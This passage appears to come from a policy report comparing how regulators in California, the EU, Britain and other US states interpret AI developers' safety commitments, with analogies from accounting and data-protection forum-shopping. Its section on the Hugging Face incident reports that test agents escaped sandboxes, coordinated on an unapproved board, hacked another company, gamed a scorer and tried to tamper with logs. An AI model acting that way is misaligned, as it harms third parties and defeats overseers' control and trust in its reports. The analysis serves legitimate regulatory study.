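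OpenAI's reading is more defensible than Calvin allowed. The column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it makes sense to match each safeguard to a risk in the same row. The only misalignment risk in that row involves autonomy. A separate table requires a report on misalignment when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category. This requirement would add little for cybersecurity if High capability alone already triggered the safeguards.

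Even so, the Midas Project's reading is more natural. OpenAI wrote "require" and attached no condition to it. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a company can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate a model's lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report, rather than treat it as a reason not to write one.

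Even under OpenAI's reading, someone would have to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This progress doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

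OpenAI was uncertain about both capabilities, but it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of it. A common interpreter could say what the clause means, but it would have to make its own technical judgement to decide how much evidence of autonomy is enough.

The safeguard mattered in practice. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applied to internal development as well as external deployment. That statement does not settle what the company meant in April 2025.

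### What each authority would have to decide

California's attorney general had not said whether there was an investigation, so the analysis here is again inference from the texts.

A California official would first need to establish that SB 53 binds OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework. In the replies Nolan quotes, OpenAI didn't dispute this, only the meaning of the clause. The official would then have to choose between what the clause appears to mean and what OpenAI says it meant. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the reason for the rule still applies, because only OpenAI could have written the condition into the table.

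The official would also have to decide whether the note in the system card explained the framework or changed it. If it explained the framework, the condition was already part of it. If it made a material change, OpenAI had to follow SB 53's procedure for revising a framework, and the change could not excuse a release that had already happened. The IFRS Foundation faces the same question when it maintains that agenda decisions add nothing to the Standards. But the answer doesn't affect any accounts of the Interpretations Committee's own, whereas OpenAI was explaining a rule that applied to its own product.

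The AI Office could not yet fine anyone in February 2026. In a similar case now, it would look at the framework the company had submitted under the Code of Practice, and that copy might state the condition explicitly. It could also ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable, whatever the clause meant.

A British official might be the most lenient. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach through public updates, and the note in the system card could count as one. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to the model and found a way around its cyber safeguards after about ten hours of manual testing, but it did not rule on whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

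### How an ambiguous promise protects its author

OpenAI also told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". That statement could itself violate SB 53's ban on misleading claims of compliance, unless the good-faith exception applies.

The exception has two parts. Good faith concerns whether the company honestly believed what it said, and reasonableness concerns whether the belief was one a sensible reader of the framework could hold. Suppose a judge had to rule on both the missing safeguards and the statement of confidence, and found that GPT-5.3-Codex did lack long-range autonomy:

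| The judge's view of the clause | Did OpenAI break its framework? | Is it liable for saying it complied? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reading is correct | No | No |
| The Midas Project's reading is correct, but OpenAI's was reasonable | Yes | No, if it spoke in good faith |
| The Midas Project's reading is correct, and OpenAI's was unreasonable | Yes | Yes, if the statement was materially false or misleading |

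Ambiguity helps the developer in the middle row. If OpenAI had written "regardless of autonomy" in the safeguards column, it would have been very difficult to call its later reading reasonable. Leaving the point unclear, even by accident, gave it a defence against the charge of misleading the public. The ambiguity also helps in the first row, because it makes the breach harder to prove. A developer that writes precise promises gives up both advantages, although the public learns more from them.

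OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous supports the argument that an honest reader could reach the company's conclusion. But the admission also proves that, by the day of the release, OpenAI knew others might read the clause differently, so a judge might expect it to mention the ambiguity whenever it claimed to comply. OpenAI had disclosed the ambiguity in the system card, which makes bad faith harder to show.

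The protection should also weaken over time, because a developer can't easily claim that it is reasonable to keep relying on a reading after a court or the attorney general has publicly rejected it. If nobody rules on a reading, developers can still use it.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. The good-faith exception lowers that standard slightly further for a company whose plan is vague.

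### Does one company make different promises to California and the EU?

OpenAI gives California and the EU the same public text, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published three months after the Codex dispute. So OpenAI, at least, does not openly describe a promise differently to the two governments. Anthropic's compliance framework also addresses more than one law.

The public can't tell whether the full text in Brussels matches the published version. If the AI Office's copy of OpenAI's framework defined "deployment", for example, the office could settle what the word means, while a Californian official would have to argue about it.

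OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework leaves out some harms that SB 53 and the EU's Code cover, so the company needed something else for regulators. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above SB 53's threshold. It also excludes persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies, while the EU's Code covers harmful manipulation.

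If OpenAI included a promise about manipulation in a document written for both the EU and California, California's attorney general could argue that SB 53 obliges the company to keep it, even if the promise was meant to satisfy the EU. OpenAI could answer that SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid this argument would write separate documents, and the public could then compare the two.

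### Silence from the authorities

The 63 people who signed the Google letter hold public office, but they did not speak for the British government. A minister, Feryal Clark, had already answered two written questions on the subject that summer. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes both exchanges in *Google* (2025). In the first, a member asked whether the government would discuss compliance with Google. Clark replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in regular discussions with developers. The second question asked for an assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 7 July Clark repeated her earlier answer word for word and offered no assessment.

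The government was no more forthcoming in January 2026, when a member asked whether the institute had tested other companies' latest models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records its reply that it does not give "a running commentary" on such tests. The member assumed that Google had provided access to Gemini 3 before release, so Google's practice may have changed without any official saying that the Seoul commitments required it.

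A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI. That is ordinary practice for a prosecutor and doesn't mean the office agreed with OpenAI.

Officials may still have formed a view. The AI Security Institute could have told Google in one of their regular discussions what it thinks paragraph VIII requires. Other developers would have no chance to follow that reading, and an official in Sacramento or Brussels could contradict it without knowing it existed.

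## How would each authority classify the same incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California official said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, while the European Commission used its powers under the AI Act to demand information about it. The case could show how much of that difference comes from the wording of the two laws and how much from how officials read them.

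### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and was running the models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but an internal research model of comparable scale was mainly responsible.

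Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe a hack that agents coordinated over several days on a message board nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

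About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to find the test's answers, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests. Nobody was hurt. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

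### SB 53's clauses on actual harm

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Both clauses are unambiguous when applied to this incident.

The clause on "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" could cover the incident slightly more easily. The agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control. Both are listed routes to catastrophe, so on a broad reading the risk materialised. The cost of Hugging Face's clean-up would then be enough, because the clause sets no minimum level of harm.

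The narrow reading is much better. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it would be odd to say that such a risk has materialised when nothing on that scale has happened. The broad reading would also make the clause on loss of control almost redundant. If any harm from an escaped model counted, the legislature would have had little reason to limit that clause to death and injury.

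### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

That leaves the clause on deception, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also identifies as the only one that might apply. The outcome depends on four phrases.

| Phrase in SB 53 | Best narrow reading | Best broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | The agents tried to fool a scoring program, not OpenAI | OpenAI relied on the scorer and the logs, so falsifying them deceives OpenAI |
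| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Escaping oversight has to be the purpose of the deception | It is enough that the deception helped the agents get around oversight |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and the agents hacked | "This behavior" means deceiving the developer, which OpenAI was not testing |
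| "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | A small loss at one company reveals little about the risk of mass casualties | Hundreds of agents evaded control and attacked a company unsupervised |

The broad reading of "deceptive techniques" looks stronger than it did at first. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the investigators' finding about the logs came a month later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had described the models as acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", but that motive does not rule out deception.

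It's less clear that the deception was meant to subvert controls or monitoring. A scoring program measures success and doesn't restrain the agents. Logs can be a form of monitoring, so the answer depends largely on which logs the agents tried to change and whether OpenAI used them to watch the agents or only to score the test.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", though some press coverage made it sound wider. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion presumably exists so that a developer can tempt a model to deceive it without having to report every time the model does. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack targets inside a sandbox, and Arnold and Llerena say that, as far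 as they knew, OpenAI had not even contemplated an attack on a real company. The broad reading is clearly better here.

Arnold and Llerena think "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest phrase to satisfy, because the harm was small and most improvements in a model's capabilities increase what it could do if something went wrong. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the narrow reading some further support. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, so the breach may be a poor guide to the danger from those products.

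On the other hand, the word "demonstrates" puts the focus on what an incident reveals, and an incident that does little damage can reveal a lot. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A California State Assembly committee analysis describes incident reports as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", which suggests that an event can matter before it does much damage. The legislature's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally also supports this reading.

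SB 53 sets no baseline for judging whether a risk has increased. The comparison could be with the risk from the previous model or with the developer's earlier estimate. If an incident shows that everyone had underestimated a risk, the risk is higher than the developer's estimate but not necessarily higher than it was with the previous model.

The structure of the clause favours OpenAI, because an incident is reportable only if the broad reading succeeds on all four phrases. If an official gave the broad reading a 70 per cent chance on each phrase, and the phrases were independent, it would succeed on all four only about 24 per cent of the time. An official could therefore side with OpenAI's critics on most of the phrases and still reasonably conclude that OpenAI had nothing to report.

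Other duties under SB 53 don't depend on this definition. An official who found no critical safety incident could still ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, which must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has a category that fits the breach far more easily. According to METR's summary, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone.

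A company could argue that this category covers only breaches of the developer's own security, since METR's example is the theft of model weights. That would not help OpenAI, whose agents also compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI could also argue that access to five datasets isn't "serious", but this seems unlikely to persuade many officials when the agents had spent more than two days inside another company's systems.

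OpenAI has a better argument that the AI Act did not apply at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model, so on a narrow reading neither the Act nor the Code governed it.

A Commission official took a broader view, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The weakness of this view is that the exclusion depends on whether someone has placed the model on the market, and it is not obvious that an escape counts as doing so.

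Recital 115 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the Commission better support. Under it, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But a recital helps people interpret a regulation and can't override its articles. "Development" might also mean further work on a model already on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German account of the dispute, notes that the Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents reached real systems, although OpenAI had not intended it.

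The AI Office may have a simpler argument, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. OpenAI's first statement implies this by distinguishing Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model", and the exclusion can't easily cover a model that customers were using. The office would then have to establish how much Sol contributed to the breach.

### New York, Illinois and Britain

If the same breach happened in 2027, officials in New York and Illinois would apply California's definition to it. They would have to interpret the same four phrases and could reach a different conclusion from California's.

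They would also have a shorter deadline. If the deadlines ran from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, reports would be due on 24 July in New York and Illinois, on 26 July in the EU and on 5 August in California. But it is unclear when OpenAI discovered the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Willison recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and found they no longer worked.

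Even then, OpenAI may not have known about the logs, and without evidence of deception it had no critical safety incident to discover. The outside investigators needed six days on site to form their view, twice the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. A cautious company would report on suspicion, but one that read the definition strictly could argue that the 72 hours had not begun. Arnold and Llerena object to this arrangement because a report is meant to produce information, and here a company needs that information to know whether to report.

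Britain has no equivalent category, because the Seoul commitments contain no duty to report incidents. Its officials could ask OpenAI what happened, but OpenAI could decline to answer. They could also offer to test the models again, or say publicly that OpenAI had fallen short of its promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. The UK government promised to build on the Seoul commitments with "binding requirements" for the companies developing the most powerful AI, but it has not enacted them.

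### What OpenAI reported and how officials responded

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations during tests, had briefed the Commission before their incidents became public. A briefing isn't necessarily a formal report under the Code, and the officials left open whether they would follow up more formally.

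In September, the Commission did confirm that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but about a different event. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used a German wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. This is probably the clearest divergence so far, since OpenAI reported to Brussels an event that California's law did not require it to report to Sacramento. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so filing one doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to do so.

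The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests on the same subjects. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these requests to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It had not announced any finding of a violation at that point.

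At a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, he did not specify which requirement was missing. He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their finding about the logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't address the evidence of deception.

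Legislators mostly responded by asking for stronger measures. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if the governor had not vetoed it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September he joined the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws in calling for an industry pact on the pace of AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

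Other states without a frontier AI law also got involved. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, gives the coalition's account, in which OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI calls the main model internal-only, so the parties were describing the facts differently before anyone applied a legal definition.

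California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. He called the incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law but does not mention SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

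Bonta's suit doesn't contradict Snow, because it relies on different laws. The Office of Emergency Services had considered whether OpenAI owed the state a report, while Bonta alleges that the company tested dangerous models carelessly and misled the public about it. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has yet examined these allegations.

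### Changing one fact

Suppose one person had been hurt, for instance because a hospital lost access to software it obtained through Hugging Face. The case would be fairly easy for the three states, because loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident. Officials would not need to decide whether the agents were deceptive or how much the risk had increased. OpenAI's evaluation would not matter either, because the exclusion applies only to the clause on deception. Officials might still disagree about what caused the injury or what "loss of control" means, though California's attorney general has already invoked loss of control against OpenAI. In the EU, the argument about research models would remain.

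Suppose that nobody was hurt, but the agents were doing routine programming for OpenAI's engineers when they broke out. There would be no disagreement about the evaluation, but the other three phrases would be as contentious as before, so California could still conclude that OpenAI had nothing to report. In the EU, the dispute would instead be about whether ordinary internal work counts as "research, development or prototyping", unless the model was already on the European market.

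### Text or reading?

Most of the divergence between authorities comes from differences in the legal texts, which only legislators could remove. The EU's Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, while California's definition covers a breach that harms nobody only if a model also deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk. Britain has no reporting duty.

How officials read the texts still affects whether the differences between them matter. If all officials took the narrow reading and considered only the internal model, no authority would require a report. If they all took the broad reading, every authority except Britain's would require one once the New York and Illinois laws were in force. California and the EU reached different results partly because a Californian official read a demanding definition narrowly and a Commission official read the scope of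 the AI Act broadly.

Only the three American states could read the commitment differently in the strict sense here, mainly over the clause on deception. They have not done so yet, because only California's law was in force.

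## Can a developer choose the most favourable reader?

A company can profit from a disagreement between authorities only if three things are true:

- The authorities read the same commitment differently, on a point that costs the company something.
- The company can change which authority decides, for less than the strict reading would cost it.
- The favourable decision counts elsewhere, because other authorities have to accept it or because it weakens the case they could bring.

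Some companies have been able to choose their authority easily in accounting and data protection, so we can see what they gained. AI developers have much less choice of authority, but they can often choose the text that an authority reads, and in Illinois they will choose the auditor who reads it first.

### Choosing a supervisor for company accounts

The EU's Transparency Directive, which governs what listed companies must publish, gives each company a "home Member State" whose authority supervises its reporting. An EU company with listed shares cannot choose its home state. Under the definition reproduced by Eurlexa, it is the country of the company's registered office, even if the shares trade only abroad. A 2013 amendment, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, lets a company from outside the EU choose among the member states where its securities trade on a regulated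 market. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, notes that choosing a home state also means choosing a supervisor. It also says that some companies that issue only debt, in units of more than €1,000, may choose.

A Canadian mining company whose shares trade in Frankfurt and Paris can choose whether to answer to the German or the French authority for its reporting across the EU. A French company listed in the same two cities would have to move its registered office to Germany to answer to the German authority. The Canadian company's choice normally stands until its circumstances change, for example, according to ESMA, if its securities no longer trade in its home state.

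The Canadian company can therefore choose its authority easily, and that authority's view has effect in other countries. It is much less clear that the company would know which authority is more lenient, because regulators rarely publish opposing interpretations of the same accounting rule. Even the dispute over Greek bonds produced none.

### Leaving the rules and keeping the regulator

A Swiss company listed in Zurich can choose to report under IFRS, American rules or Swiss GAAP, a simpler domestic standard. *Family identification and earnings management in listed firms* (Poretti, Jérôme and Brousseau, 2023) notes that it can also leave IFRS without any other important change in its listing or legal requirements.

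Fiechter, Halberkann and Meyer (2018), in *Determinants and consequences of a voluntary turn away from IFRS*, studied the companies that left IFRS. The Accountant reports that the same researchers had earlier found that 34 of 145 listed companies had moved to Swiss GAAP since 2008. By 2016 the total had reached 43, including the watchmaker Swatch Group, according to Mangeney (2022) in *Three Essays on Financial Information Intermediaries*.

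Hoogervorst, the IASB's chair at the time, thought companies left IFRS mainly because of its complexity and the volume of disclosure. The type of company that left fits that explanation. Missonier-Piera (2015) compared 62 companies in matched pairs and found that those that left were on average smaller, less profitable and less exposed to foreign markets than those that stayed. Such companies have less use for accounts that foreign investors can read easily.

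Leaving had moderate drawbacks. Mangeney found that fewer analysts followed the companies afterwards and that forecasts of their earnings became less accurate. Foreign analysts and those new to Swiss GAAP accounted for most of the effect, while local analysts who already knew the Swiss rules became more accurate. Mangeney notes that Fiechter and his co-authors did not predict harm to the companies in the capital markets.

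Poretti and colleagues found that companies carrying their controlling family's name managed their reported earnings more in the first year after leaving IFRS than non-family companies that had also left. They attribute this to the loss of comparability with earlier years, which makes manipulation temporarily harder to detect. A developer that substantially rewrites its safety framework might also be harder to scrutinise, because outsiders could no longer easily compare this year's promises with last year's.

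The Swiss companies stayed under the same enforcement system but chose a different text for it to apply to them. They did not find a more favourable interpreter of IFRS.

EU law requires listed companies to use IFRS in their consolidated accounts. In *Deviations from the Mandatory Adoption of IFRS in the European Union*, Pownall and Wieczynska (2018) found that more than 17 per cent of EU companies' financial statements still did not use IFRS in 2012. They concluded that some companies had exploited exemptions and that others "simply failed to comply".

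A similarly titled reply, *Deviations from the Mandatory Adoption of IFRS in Europe* (2023), disputes the second conclusion. It uses data collected by hand from annual reports, national registries and stock exchanges, and finds no illegal avoidance in Germany, the UK, Austria or Portugal in the years checked. The commercial database used in the original study contained many errors, most often recording that a company published consolidated accounts when it did not. The reply covers four countries, but Germany and the UK alone supplied 41 per cent of the original sample for 2012, so the claim of widespread lawbreaking now looks weak.

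Companies can legally avoid the EU's IFRS requirement because it covers companies on "EU-regulated" markets, and many stock exchanges also run a second market under their own rules, where IFRS is often optional. The reply cites research showing that more than half of the EU's initial public offerings in 2005–07 took place on these second markets, and that most of the companies chose local accounting rules. It also cites a study of German companies that moved down from the regulated market. Companies that authorities had censured for poor reporting were more likely to move, and their share prices tended to fall afterwards. About half of the companies that moved kept using IFRS anyway.

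The German finding is the best sign in accounting that companies move away from an unwelcome reader. It is only a correlation, and financial trouble may lead companies both to report badly and to want a cheaper listing. The fall in share prices suggests that investors noticed the move and valued the companies lower because of it.

### Ireland and the General Data Protection Regulation

Data protection is a closer match to forum-shopping. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, the national regulator in the country where it has its main EU establishment. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead authority.

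Most of these companies settled in Ireland before the GDPR existed, partly for the low taxes, so their location doesn't prove that they wanted an Irish regulator. An Irish office also doesn't guarantee an Irish lead authority. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million after finding that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. Google therefore had no lead authority for that processing, and France could act alone. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine.

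The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a seat. The board can bind the lead authority by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time.

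WhatsApp, which Meta owns, was the first large test of this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission investigated whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough how it used their data. According to the commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022), it circulated a draft in December 2020, eight authorities objected, and it triggered the dispute procedure on 3 June 2021. The board ruled on 28 July and told Ireland to reassess and increase the fine. The fine rose from the €30–50 million proposed in the draft to €225 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021).

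Some of the disagreement was about meaning. WhatsApp scrambled the phone numbers of people who didn't use the service but appeared in its users' contact lists. Ireland and the board applied the same definition of personal data, but Ireland thought the scrambled numbers no longer met it, and the board decided that they still did.

The board overruled Ireland twice more in cases against Meta that ended in 2023.

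| Case | Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: information given to users (September 2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook: legal basis for personalised advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook: transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

The advertising case shows the difference in interpretation most clearly. A company may process data without consent if this is "necessary" for a contract with the user. Ireland's regulator accepted that personalised advertising could be part of the service Facebook had agreed to provide. The board held that people could have the service without it. Meta also had to pay €180 million for the same practice on Instagram.

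The transfers case was closer to a disagreement about enforcement. The authorities agreed that Meta had broken the law, and Ireland planned to order it to suspend the transfers. Ireland thought adding a fine would be disproportionate, but the board required one.

Courts have mostly strengthened the board's position since then. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that personalisation counts as necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to it, which supports the board's reading. The case arose from a decision by Germany's competition authority, and the court held that competition authorities may examine GDPR compliance if they cooperate with the data protection regulators. Meta's choice of Ireland therefore had not prevented other authorities from interpreting the regulation. In January 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the Irish regulator's argument that the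 board had no power to order a wider investigation of Meta.

Companies have had one procedural success. The General Court refused in 2022 to hear WhatsApp's challenge to the board's decision, but the Court of Justice reversed that ruling in February 2026 and sent the case back. WhatsApp may still persuade a court that the board misread the regulation.

Being in Ireland didn't secure Meta the favourable reading, but it may have helped to delay the unfavourable one. Campaigners filed their complaint about Facebook's advertising on the day the GDPR took effect, and the decision came more than four and a half years later. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a delay of that length could easily be worth more than €210 million. The board also intervenes only when another authority objects, so a lenient Irish reading applies across the EU if no other authority disputes it.

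### Why moving headquarters gains an AI developer little

OpenAI has used the GDPR's lead-authority system. When Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI had no European establishment, so each national authority could act separately. In February 2024, an Irish company took responsibility for European users' data, and Ireland's data protection authority became the lead authority.

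The developer of a general-purpose model cannot choose its regulator under the AI Act, because the Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on these models. OpenAI could move responsibility for compliance from its Irish company to a Maltese or French one, but the Commission's AI Office would still be in charge. The Act followed several years of argument about Ireland, though the small number of developers was also a good reason to have one supervisor.

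Moving out of the EU wouldn't exempt a developer from the Act either. The Act's safety duties cover every developer above the computing threshold whose model "is or will be deployed in the EU", as METR puts it. The American state laws set their thresholds by computing power and revenue, which don't fall when a company moves its head office from San Francisco to Austin. A developer that still offered its models in California, New York and Illinois would have to expect all three attorneys general to claim authority over it.

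Moving would have a few minor effects. According to METR, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees based in California, so safety staff moved to Texas would lose those protections. California's attorney general might then hear less about what the company was doing, even though the law still applied. Moving headquarters would also change which home government the company was meant to share confidential details with under the Seoul commitments, but no government can penalise a breach of those commitments.

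SB 53 gives developers one small choice of reader, on incident reports. If California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal rule as an adequate substitute for the state's, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Otherwise, a developer answers to each state separately unless Congress replaces the state laws.

A favourable decision also has little formal value elsewhere. If California's attorney general accepted that a limited release wasn't deployment, New York's could still sue over the same release. But the Californian view would help the developer rely on the good-faith exception, because a reading is easier to defend as reasonable when another state's attorney general shares it. A developer therefore has some reason to ask the friendliest authority for its opinion first. A favourable opinion would protect it against the charge of misleading the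 public, though not necessarily against that of breaking its framework.

### Refusing the Code or signing part of it

Developers can't easily choose their authority, so they have more reason to choose their text, as the Swiss companies did. The EU's Code of Practice lets them do this because it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in full, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

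When Meta announced its refusal in July 2025, it said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis. In METR's summary, the Act itself requires a developer to assess and reduce risks, secure its models, and track and report incidents. The Code adds duties to write a safety framework, submit a report with each new model and maintain particular forms of internal governance. It also sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents, where the Act requires only that they be reported "without undue delay".

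Refusing the Code leaves Meta with a looser text, but the Commission still decides whether Meta's other means of showing compliance are adequate. Its officials will probably use the Code as their benchmark, since it is the most detailed account of what they consider sufficient. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. If SB 53 requires Meta to publish a framework in California, Meta will have to write one even without signing the Code, and officials in Brussels will be able to read it.

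A signatory that misses the five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach has plainly departed from the Code. Meta, which did not sign, could still argue that a report on the eighth day came without undue delay. Whether that freedom is worth the extra scrutiny depends on how often Meta expects to need it.

xAI's choice matters less here. The Code has three chapters, and the two that xAI declined concern transparency and copyright. On safety, xAI has accepted the same text as OpenAI, and the AI Office reads it for both.

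### Releasing a model in some markets only

A developer can also avoid an authority it dislikes by not releasing a model in that jurisdiction. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta's main concern was reportedly the GDPR's treatment of training data, not the AI Act. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, withheld the multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU.

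The separation was incomplete, because Meta's licence still let people in Europe use products that other companies had built on the models. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that builds a model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider if the original developer clearly excluded the EU. This benefits the developer but is bad for safety, because the AI Act's duties move to a business that didn't train the model and may know little about how it behaves.

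A developer that withholds a model from Europe gets no decision there and no European sales, rather than a better decision, so withholding isn't quite forum-shopping. That may be tolerable for a model the company gives away, such as Meta's Llama, but a company that sells subscriptions would lose revenue from one of the world's largest markets. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the order of March 2023 and restored it about four weeks later, once it had added privacy information and ways for users to object.

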